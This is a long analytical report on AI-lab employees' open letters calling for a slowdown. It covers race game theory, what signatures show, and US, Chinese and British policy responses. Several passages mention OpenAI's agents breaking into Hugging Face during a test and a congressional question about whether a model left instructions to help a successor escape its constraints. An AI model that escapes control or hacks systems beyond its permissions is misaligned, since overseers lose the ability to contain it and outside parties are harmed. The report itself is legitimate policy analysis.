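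John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed to create "common knowledge". He wanted people at each company to know that people at the others saw a possible need to coordinate. Creating common knowledge had also been a purpose of the 2023 extinction statement and the February 2026 letter on military AI.

Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people "in China & the US and at the various labs" saw that the others also wanted to slow down. The July letter could do little to show that people in China wanted this, because almost all of its signers worked at American companies.

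Jason Wolfe of OpenAI strongly agreed with the company's statement that democratic processes, rather than individual labs, should settle the pace of AI progress. He added that voters and officials couldn't make such decisions without information that the companies hold. Prakash Murugesan, a research engineer at Meta, likewise didn't trust any single private company to set the safety rules. He wanted scientists, engineers and government leaders who answer to the public to set them.

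Someone who signs for Wolfe's reason has to accept that voters might choose to go faster. It is also unclear which country's voters should decide. The letter is a request to the US government, and Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, welcomed this. An anonymous signer at OpenAI wanted an effort "not tied to any individual country or organization".

### How far the signers disagreed

Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned AI at OpenAI, expected new models every couple of weeks, each making misuse and misalignment more dangerous. He thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. He signed a request for tools that would make such measures possible because he saw no reason not to try to have the option.

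His colleague Vie McCoy signed the same text but opposed a stop, and promised followers who want faster progress to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". By slowing down, Grace Atwood of Anthropic meant moving more of the industry's effort into safety, not doing less research and development. If a government proposed a two-year halt, Carroll might welcome it and McCoy would probably want a guaranteed end date, but it wouldn't be what Atwood asked for.

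They also disagreed about what a slowdown would cost. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Carlsmith disagrees, because a delay would also postpone any benefits of safe superintelligence, such as cures for diseases. He tries to work out when waiting is worth it:

- About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. If safe superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, each year of delay would cost the average person a 0.75 per cent chance of dying.
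- He puts the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation's prospects without any help from AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 per cent a year. Safe superintelligence might remove this risk too.

On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than a threshold of 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today and how much to future generations. Carlsmith thinks safety researchers could easily lower the risk by that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

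Carlsmith's figures are rough, but they show that the disagreement should be less about the size of the danger than about how fast researchers can reduce it. If researchers are making quick progress, even people impatient for the benefits of AI should want to wait. Once progress stops, further delay postpones those benefits without reducing the danger, so Carlsmith is wary of demands for formal proof of safety or near-total consensus before a pause can end.

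### The race as a game

A simple game shows why Gao wanted coordination. Two companies each choose to pace or race. If both pace, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they take more risks and neither gets ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 for winning the market and the other gets 1. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

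| This company's choice | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Race, with a penalty of 2 detected with probability *p* | 4 − 2*p* | 2 − 2*p* |

Without a penalty, a company does better by racing whatever the other company does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other paces, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. So both companies race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and even a manager who sincerely prefers that everyone pace does better by racing.

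A promise to pace doesn't help either, because each company would gain by breaking it. Suppose a company caught racing faces a penalty of 2, such as a fine or the loss of access to chips. If inspectors catch a racing company with probability *p*, its expected penalty is 2*p*. When the other company paces, pacing is the better choice if 3 > 4 − 2*p*, and when the other company races, it is better if 1 > 2 − 2*p*. Both conditions hold when *p* is greater than one half.

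If inspectors catch three violators in four, for example, a company that races alone scores 2.5, less than the 3 it would score if the companies paced together. If they catch only one in four, racing alone scores 3.5 and the agreement collapses. A bigger penalty can make up for weak inspection. Racing always gains a company 1 point in this game before any penalty, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must be more than 1. With a one-in-four chance, the penalty would have to be more than 4.

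This is why signers ask for verification, a way to check that others keep an agreement. Wolfe wanted the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". Dawn Song of Meta wrote that any system for pacing AI development must be international, because no single lab or country can control the pace while everyone else is racing. Song added that the system must be measurable, because governments need evaluations they can check.

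Inspectors also need to avoid false alarms. If they have probability *f* of wrongly penalising a company that is pacing, pacing loses some of its value, and *p*, the probability of catching a violator, must exceed *f* by more than one half. If inspectors wrongly penalised one pacing company in ten, they would have to catch more than six violators in ten. A test that can't distinguish safety research from work on more capable models would therefore weaken an agreement even if it caught most violators.

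### When confidence might be enough

Carlsmith thinks the prisoner's dilemma may make the situation look harder than it is. In one of his examples, a country expects a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too, since winning lowers the risk by ten percentage points and puts the country in charge afterwards. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 per cent, and the country may well decide that winning isn't worth it.

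For the two companies, this means racing alone could be worth less than 4. Suppose it is worth 2.5, because the winner also faces the danger. Each company then does best to pace if the other paces, but still does best to race if the other races. This makes the game a stag hunt, like the one in the 2025 debate about speaking out.

How confident does a company need to be? Let *q* be the probability it gives to the other company pacing:

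- Pacing is worth 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*), which is 1 + 2*q*.
- Racing is worth 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which is 2 + 0.5*q*.

Pacing is better when *q*, the probability that the other side also paces, is greater than two thirds, even without a penalty for cheating. An open letter can't detect cheating, but it can raise *q*, so Schulman's reason for signing is much stronger in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. The letter's effect would still be limited, because most signers don't decide what their companies do.

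Carlsmith adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt. If American officials announce that China will obviously race, Chinese officials have less reason to hold back, which may make the prediction come true.

### What the game leaves out

Real races have more than two players, and adding members to an agreement makes it more useful but harder to trust. If a company has one competitor and is 90 per cent confident that it will pace, that exceeds the two-thirds threshold in the stag hunt above. If the company has five competitors, is 90 per cent confident in each of them separately, and thinks that one defector would ruin the agreement, the chance that all five pace is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, which is below the threshold.

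States are harder to bind than companies. A government can inspect two companies in its own country and fine whichever one cheats, but no authority has the same power over the United States and China. Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international limits. He also doubts that the world should want an authority with that much power, since it could itself be dangerous. He still thinks existing tools such as treaties, inspection bodies and export controls could help.

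Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, made a similar distinction in his comment on the July letter. He thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily, but he was much more worried that governments racing each other would accept terrible risks.

The game also assumes that both players see the danger and would prefer to slow down together. A player who thinks the danger is imaginary may prefer that everyone race. Carlsmith points out that such a player isn't in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because it would race whatever the others did and wouldn't want a joint slowdown. A large enough penalty could still change its behaviour, but it would have no reason to agree to the penalty.

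The most serious gap in the signers' reasoning is probably that they tend to describe the race as a problem everyone would like to escape, even though Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has publicly argued against slowing down. Verification helps people who want an agreement but don't trust each other, and it wouldn't persuade anyone who opposes one.

### The argument for staying

The employees and executives who call for limits work for companies that are in the race they warn about. Anthropic defends its own participation by arguing that powerful AI may be coming whatever it does, so it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to less careful developers. The company calls this a calculated bet in a passage quoted in Frazier (2026), *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*.

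The best objection is that every careful developer also adds to the race. It hires talented people, trains powerful models and gives its competitors a reason to hurry. Frazier notes that Dario Amodei left OpenAI because he feared it did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. OpenAI then gained another strong competitor.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the two effects. Suppose two careless companies would each create a 60 per cent risk of catastrophe if they built superintelligence first, and a careful company would create a 50 per cent risk. If the careful company joins them and has a one-in-three chance of being first, the overall risk falls from 60 per cent to about 57 per cent. But if the extra competition makes all three rush, adding five percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk rises to about 62 per cent, and the careful company has made the world more dangerous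 despite being the safest of the three.

Nobody knows the true numbers, and a careful company might also do good that this sum leaves out, such as supporting laws its competitors oppose. But the argument for joining is suspiciously easy to make, because any founder who trusts himself more than his competitors can use it to start another company. If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, and both are speeding up the race.

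The argument also depends on powerful AI coming regardless. An effective binding international limit would make this premise false and leave much less reason to have a careful company at the frontier. People who sincerely make the argument should therefore welcome such a limit, and they can work at Anthropic while asking governments to restrain the whole industry without contradicting themselves.

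In the 2025 debate under *Safety researchers should take public stance*, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable thought the work was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence, but counted speeding up AI development as a cost. The employee would probably have quit if many people at other labs had felt the same way, but instead felt like they were playing against "defect-bot", a program that never cooperates.

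Safety researchers have a separate argument for working at AI companies, because they don't directly make models more capable. In November 2025, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. Nanda thought people who are very worried about AI should join a frontier company only if they expect to reduce the danger overall. He believed his own job did this, through his research and his influence on how Google DeepMind builds its models.

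Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau, who started the 2025 debate, doubted that such influence lasts. They thought a company could gradually narrow what an employee could do, through small compromises that each seemed reasonable at the time. They suggested that anyone thinking of joining ask how surprised they would be to end up leaving with regrets, or getting along and not pushing very hard for change.

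Nate Soares went further, arguing that companies use alignment research to justify their riskiest work. He thought policymakers would be much more likely to notice that something was wrong if all alignment researchers resigned together and explained why. Nanda replied that a company could easily replace them in the eyes of officials, because many engineers work on making models follow instructions, which looks like alignment research to an outsider, and most of them would not resign. Nanda is probably right about quiet departures. He accepted that a mass resignation with public statements would have some effect but was unsure how much.

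### Why some insiders did not sign

Insiders rarely announce that they have refused to sign a letter. Most of the reasons they have given for holding back come from a single 2025 debate about publicly supporting a ban.

Some opposed a ban on its merits. Nanda didn't think aligning AI was so hard that every plan based on current methods would fail. The OpenAI employee who wanted to ban only dangerous superintelligence also thought a wider ban would break promises. This person expected that dangerous systems would take a long time to arrive and that many people would work to prevent disaster once the danger became apparent.

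One Anthropic employee thought a moratorium lasting decades would probably be an improvement, but didn't campaign for one in 2025. The employee was much less keen on a moratorium that still allowed work on better chips and algorithms, since developers could use both to advance quickly once it ended. The employee also feared a backlash if most voters hated the policy, and preferred to prepare for a push after "warning shots", accidents serious enough to change people's minds.

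Nanda also thought an insider could do more good in private. He suggested circulating a memo within the company or sharing frightening examples of AI behaviour in popular internal channels. Colleagues would see these, whereas most of them don't follow what a safety researcher says in public. But an internal memo doesn't reach legislators or create common knowledge between companies.

Fear of how colleagues would react also seems to keep some employees from speaking out. Buteau describes a conversation based on many he has had with friends at AI companies. He asks a friend to say publicly that an international agreement would be better than the race. The friend answers that he would lose face with his colleagues and might be fired. Buteau replies that asking for a rule that binds every company is more loyal than nagging your own company to accept a burden alone. The friend agrees with the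 logic but says "the vibes are all wrong".

However, an employer can't be the only reason people decline to sign statements they agree with. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes a statement circulated among alignment researchers, most of whom worked outside the frontier companies. Some of them agreed with the statement but declined to sign it.

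## What the signatures tell governments, and how governments have responded

Officials can rarely examine an unreleased AI model, so they have to decide how much to trust the people who build it. An insider's warning is good evidence of danger if giving it hurt the insider's own interests, and weak evidence otherwise. Governments have responded to these warnings with talks, a voluntary accord and a series of bills. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills, and neither the United States nor China had accepted a binding international limit on AI.

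### What one signature is worth

People have more reason to believe a tobacco company's chemist who says that cigarettes cause cancer than an anti-smoking campaigner who says it, because the chemist has something to lose. The same goes for an AI researcher who warns about AI when strict regulation would reduce the value of her shares. Her warning is a costly signal, meaning that she would be unlikely to risk that loss if she didn't believe what she was saying.

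A made-up example shows how much a signature should change an official's estimate of the danger from AI. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the danger is serious. She expects a certain researcher to sign a warning 80 per cent of the time if it is serious and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. In 100 such situations, he would sign in 24 of the 30 where the danger is serious and in 14 of the 70 where it isn't. The danger is serious in 24 of the 38 situations where he signs, so his signature should raise her estimate to about 63 per cent.

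Now suppose that signing is popular and requires no sacrifice, and that the researcher would sign 60 per cent of the time even if there were no serious danger. He then signs in 42 of the 70 harmless situations and in 24 of the serious ones. The danger is serious in 24 of the 66 situations in which he signs, so her estimate rises only to about 36 per cent.

A low turnout is only weak evidence that the danger isn't serious. By Andrew Trask's rough count, about 4 per cent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Suppose an official puts the chance of serious danger at 30 per cent, and an employee has an 8 per cent chance of signing if the danger is serious and a 2 per cent chance if it isn't. A signature raises the official's estimate to 63 per cent, because its weight as evidence depends only on the ratio between those two rates, which is four to one.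 A missing signature lowers the estimate only to about 29 per cent, because most employees wouldn't sign in either case.

### Why a thousand signatures are not a thousand pieces of evidence

If a second researcher signed independently of the first, with the same 80 and 20 per cent rates, the official's estimate would rise to about 87 per cent. A third independent signature would raise it above 96 per cent. By this arithmetic, a few signatures would make the official nearly certain, and the July letter had more than a thousand.

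The signers did not decide independently, though. They read the same research, talk to each other and sign partly because their colleagues have. If the second researcher signed only because the first did, his signature adds no evidence and the estimate should stay at 63 per cent.

Many people also joined Anthropic because they were already worried about AI, and would probably have signed regardless of what they saw there. A signature from someone who became worried after seeing the models is stronger evidence. Sam Altman might be an example of someone whose views changed this way. Axios describes him as a leading proponent of accelerating AI, and reports that July's attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". But a chief executive can have commercial reasons for sounding worried, so his change of tone is hard to interpret.

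Even a great personal sacrifice shows only that the signer is sincere. Jacob Coxon clearly believed what he said when he gave up his Anthropic shares, but he could still be wrong. Evan Hubinger and Jeremy Hadfield both work at Anthropic and both seem sincere, yet Hubinger is much more worried than Hadfield.

A signature is also better evidence about the danger of AI than about whether international limits would work. An engineer who trains models may know better than any official how quickly they are improving, but she probably knows less than a diplomat about whether China would keep a treaty.

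### The cases ranked by cost

This table ranks the main cases by how much those involved gave up, from most to least. The last column gives a reason someone might have done the same thing without thinking the danger was serious.

| Case | What it cost | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | His salary and all his Anthropic shares | Wanting attention |
| Named former OpenAI staff on *A Right to Warn*, 2024 | Possible legal trouble and a hostile former employer | A grievance against OpenAI |
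| Staff who backed California's SB 1047 against their employers, 2024 | Possible damage to their careers | Thinking that safety tests are sensible anyway |
| The fifteen staff who signed the call to ban superintelligence, 2025 | Possible damage to their careers, and their employer's main project if the ban succeeded | Thinking that superintelligence is too far off for a ban to matter |
| Meta's signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Disagreeing publicly with Mark Zuckerberg, for those who gave their names | Wanting the tools ready just in case |
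| Anthropic's and OpenAI's signers of the same letter | Very little | Agreeing with their managers |
| Chief executives on the extinction statement, 2023 | Almost nothing | Publicity, or a say in future rules |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. The people who backed SB 1047 were supporting a bill that could have become law within weeks, while nobody expected a ban on superintelligence that soon. But the fifteen asked for something much worse for their employers.

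Very few people spoke out in the cases where they had the most to lose. An official who judges by the number of names will therefore pay most attention to the July letter, where each name is weak evidence, and may overlook the 37 employees who openly opposed their own companies in 2024.

### The White House

Well before the July letter, the Trump administration had rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council this in September 2025, the week the red lines campaign launched.

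Advances in AI capabilities changed the administration's conduct in 2026 more than its principles. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this prompted the administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump told agencies to create a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order did not authorize compulsory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes.

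Altman was already talking to White House officials about slowing down when the July letter came out. He told reporters on Capitol Hill that pacing more capable models was "in everyone's interest". Two months later, on 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In this one-page document, the companies make four commitments:

1. They will monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems.
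2. An internal team will check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them too.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the controls and receive the reports.

Six AI executives signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They were Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it.

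Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". That seems fair, since a company can keep all four commitments while training models as fast as it likes. The July signers had asked for an international effort to build tools for pacing, but the accord involves no other government and does not provide for such tools.

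Under the accord, however, Musk and Zuckerberg have both promised to let in an outside auditor. Musk had committed xAI to nothing when he praised Amodei's first essay, and Zuckerberg had argued that companies should police themselves. The accord also leaves room for a law, since it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

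### The Security Council and the talks with China

Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Barrett (2026) wrote in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the technology executives were urging the UN to act. The Security Council can impose legal obligations on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it cannot limit AI unless both agree.

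The next day, Trump received China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington and ruled this out for now. He expected AI to be a big topic but wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and said that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi seemed to disagree. At the White House he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

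The US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither measure restricts what anyone may build. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick explanation through the channel might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack by the US government.

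Their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, lasted about an hour, and neither side has described any further agreement on AI safety. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. Trump said at the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. China's foreign ministry said he had called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but mentioned no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

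China's stated position is therefore closer than America's to what the July signers asked for. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi had also called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

These statements deserve the same scepticism as a signature that requires no sacrifice. China is behind in AI and would benefit if the Americans slowed down, so Xi might call for safeguards whether or not he feared losing control of AI. He would be more convincing if he offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, which would require a much larger sacrifice. Still, he keeps raising the subject of limits, which is evidence against the claim that China would never discuss them.

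The dispute over chips makes an agreement harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed much stricter rules than the White House has. These are the main bills on the most capable models:

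| Bill | Introduced | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan | Require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 23–24 September | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until safety rules exist |
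| American AI Security Act | 10 November | Josh Gottheimer, Mike Lawler | Require the National Security Agency to review models before release |

Sanders and Casar's bill is the only one that would outlaw superintelligence. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban, which would cover AI that surpasses people in most fields and AI able to destroy or disempower humanity. Until the department had staff and rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system built with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

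This pause would be stricter than the one in the 2023 letter, which would have let companies keep adjusting their existing models. It would also end at a clearer point than the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, because Congress could see whether the department had its staff and rules. But it would apply only under American law, so Sanders and Casar would still need an agreement with other countries to stop superintelligence worldwide.

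Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill is milder but would give the government power over a running system. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. However, the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face, which came a few days before the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

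Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to the subject of the July letter. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she wants to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties in several areas, while her version would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte, her Republican partner, has not yet agreed to the changes.

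The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections has improved the chances of a law. From January they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If every Democrat voted to override and every member was present, they would still need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

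Some Republicans might support limits on AI. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on "addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. He did not say which limits he would support.

Congress may act sooner on exports. Lawmakers are negotiating to add three bills to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026. The three bills would track AI chips sold abroad, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips there for 18 months. OpenAI and Anthropic support them, according to The Business Times. If they pass, they will be the first new federal law that insiders asked for. The rules would be binding, but they would mostly burden others, because they would restrict what China can buy without limiting what American companies can build.

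### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November, the day Amodei and Altman published their latest proposals, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on AI safety. Britain chairs the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

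- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, including science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail could become a real limit. A strict version would forbid developers to run a system unless they could show that people were able to step in. A weak version would only ask developers to do their best. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit, which may show which version Burnham has in mind.

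He has not said that the compact would be legally binding. The G20 cannot make law, and its leaders normally issue political declarations, so the compact would probably need a treaty or national laws to become binding. The G20's advantage is that the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as quoted in the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

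The compact may also come too late. Burnham said that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", but his deadline is a year away. Coxon has warned that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, about a month after the Manchester summit. If he is right, even a strong compact would leave too little time to build an inspection system.

### Whether the signatures made a difference

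Several officials have cited insiders, usually for their statements rather than the number of signatures. After Axios reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their own models, Casar said the public deserved to hear from them. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii said that with alarm nearly universal, waiting until next year was "absolutely indefensible", according to IBTimes UK. In the first week of December, Sanders told the Senate that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world" said AI could not be controlled, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

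Insiders may have given these politicians better arguments, but probably did not change their minds. Casar had introduced the House bill to ban superintelligence two months before the Axios report, and Sanders had introduced the Senate version.

Burnham relied on executives more directly. Two days before his announcement, he asked Amodei and Demis Hassabis how worried each was about the pace of progress. He also had advice from the government's own testers at the AI Security Institute, so he didn't have to infer the danger from who had signed what. The Institute was "highly uncertain" about how fast AI would advance but warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping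 Point'*.

In the United States, the order of events in July suggests that the letter had less influence than the security breach. Lieu and Moran introduced the kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and five days before the letter came out, so the letter almost certainly did not prompt the bill. The FRONTIER Act was introduced the same day but grew out of a draft from June, so neither the letter nor the breach prompted it.

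Casar's demands in August were also about incidents. He led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security lapses, and in September he said that neither had provided enough (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). One of the 23 questions sent to OpenAI was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints (Stanciuc, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, 2026).

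From August onwards, nobody can separate the breach's influence on governments from that of the insiders. The breach alarmed officials directly, but it probably also led some employees to sign the July letter and helped convince Amodei to write his September essay. Officials then heard from both. Coxon's widely read resignation thread also reached voters, so insiders may have influenced Congress through the election. Burnham was responding to a cyberattack too, after hackers disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI.

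A clearer example of a letter influencing policy comes from California in 2024, before any incident like the one at Hugging Face. *A Right to Warn* probably helped strengthen the whistleblower protections in SB 1047, and similar protections later became law. The letter had advantages over later ones because its signers asked for specific changes and knew more about the problem than anyone in the legislature.

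### Who writes the rules

AI companies' calls for regulation could also have the opposite effect, by persuading officials to let the companies draft it. In 2023, after chief executives warned about extinction, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed meetings on AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that technology executives had extraordinary access to senators, while the public and the press could not attend. The report that followed emphasised new funding and contained little about guardrails, and several bipartisan bills on AI failed.

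Hickok and Rotenberg are not neutral, because they had objected to the closed meetings at the time. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from the negotiations, and that is at least as plausible an explanation for the failed bills. Still, the secrecy makes the executives' influence harder to judge, because the Senate never published a full record of what they said.

The White House accord fits their argument better. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set their own standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. A company can choose an evaluator and help decide what the evaluator looks for.

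But the administration rejected global rules in 2025, so it would probably have preferred voluntary ones even if no executive had asked for regulation. The executives' support may better explain why the accord contains outside audits and board committees than why it is voluntary.

The bills in Congress are evidence against the argument. Executives had been calling for regulation for more than three years when Sanders and Casar proposed prison sentences and a ban on the companies' main goal. Gottheimer's bill would also take the review of new models away from the companies. He argued in November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity or security clearances to replace the government.

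The US government may not have the capacity either. CAISI, the body that Amodei suggested could set thresholds for dangerous models, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If Congress gave it the power to stop a training run but not much more money, its staff would have to rely on the companies for the tests, expertise and much of the evidence.

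## The charges of hypocrisy, regulatory capture and collusion

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eleven days later, Dario Amodei asked Congress for a law that could stop companies like his from training dangerous models. Some critics called this hypocrisy, because Anthropic keeps building the technology it warns about. Others called it regulatory capture, arguing that the rules would mainly protect Anthropic from competitors. In September, subscribers had sued four AI companies, alleging that they had colluded to slow AI development.

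David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, has made versions of all three charges. In a 13 September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that they should stop pretending they needed anyone's permission or a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

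### Building what they warn about

Many signers of the July letter work on the models they want governments to be able to slow, and own shares that gain value if those models sell. Anthropic's record makes the charge of hypocrisy harder to dismiss. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

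The companies reply that stopping alone would change little, because their competitors would carry on. Sacks disputes this. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly on the most capable AI and that both claim their lead is widening. If so, the two companies could slow its development on their own.

The duopoly was doubtful by November, when Google's Gemini 4 Neon was one point behind OpenAI's best model and four behind Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Sacks's solution also has a legal problem, because it would be an agreement between competitors. He told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Five days later, the subscribers sued over an alleged agreement to slow down.

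The companies' reply explains why Anthropic keeps training models, but it doesn't excuse the broken pledge, since Anthropic already had competitors when it made it. A promise to pause that lapses when rivals are close gives no protection when competition is most intense. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation of how the company would find out that it couldn't, and after February there is good reason to doubt the assurance.

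The dropped pledge also supports the case for a law, because it shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Amodei himself wrote that people should not count on big technology companies to solve the whole problem by regulating themselves. He may also be right about the danger even if he is a hypocrite.

### What conduct would show sincerity

Calling for limits can cost an executive who owns shares a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how likely she thinks the limits are to pass. Suppose she owns 1 per cent of a company worth $1.3 trillion, and a binding slowdown would cut its value by a fifth. The law would cost her $2.6 billion. But if she sees only a 1 per cent chance that Congress will pass it, asking for it costs her $26 million on average, and less if the request brings her company goodwill.

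Investors don't seem to have expected Amodei's proposals to hurt Anthropic much. Its shares rose more than 10 per cent on the day of his November essay, The Business Times reported. The essay may have had nothing to do with the rise, since the shares were recovering from a fall the week before and Reuters reported that day that the company was planning an announcement about encryption. The investment firm Wedbush expected no material effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs in the near term, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

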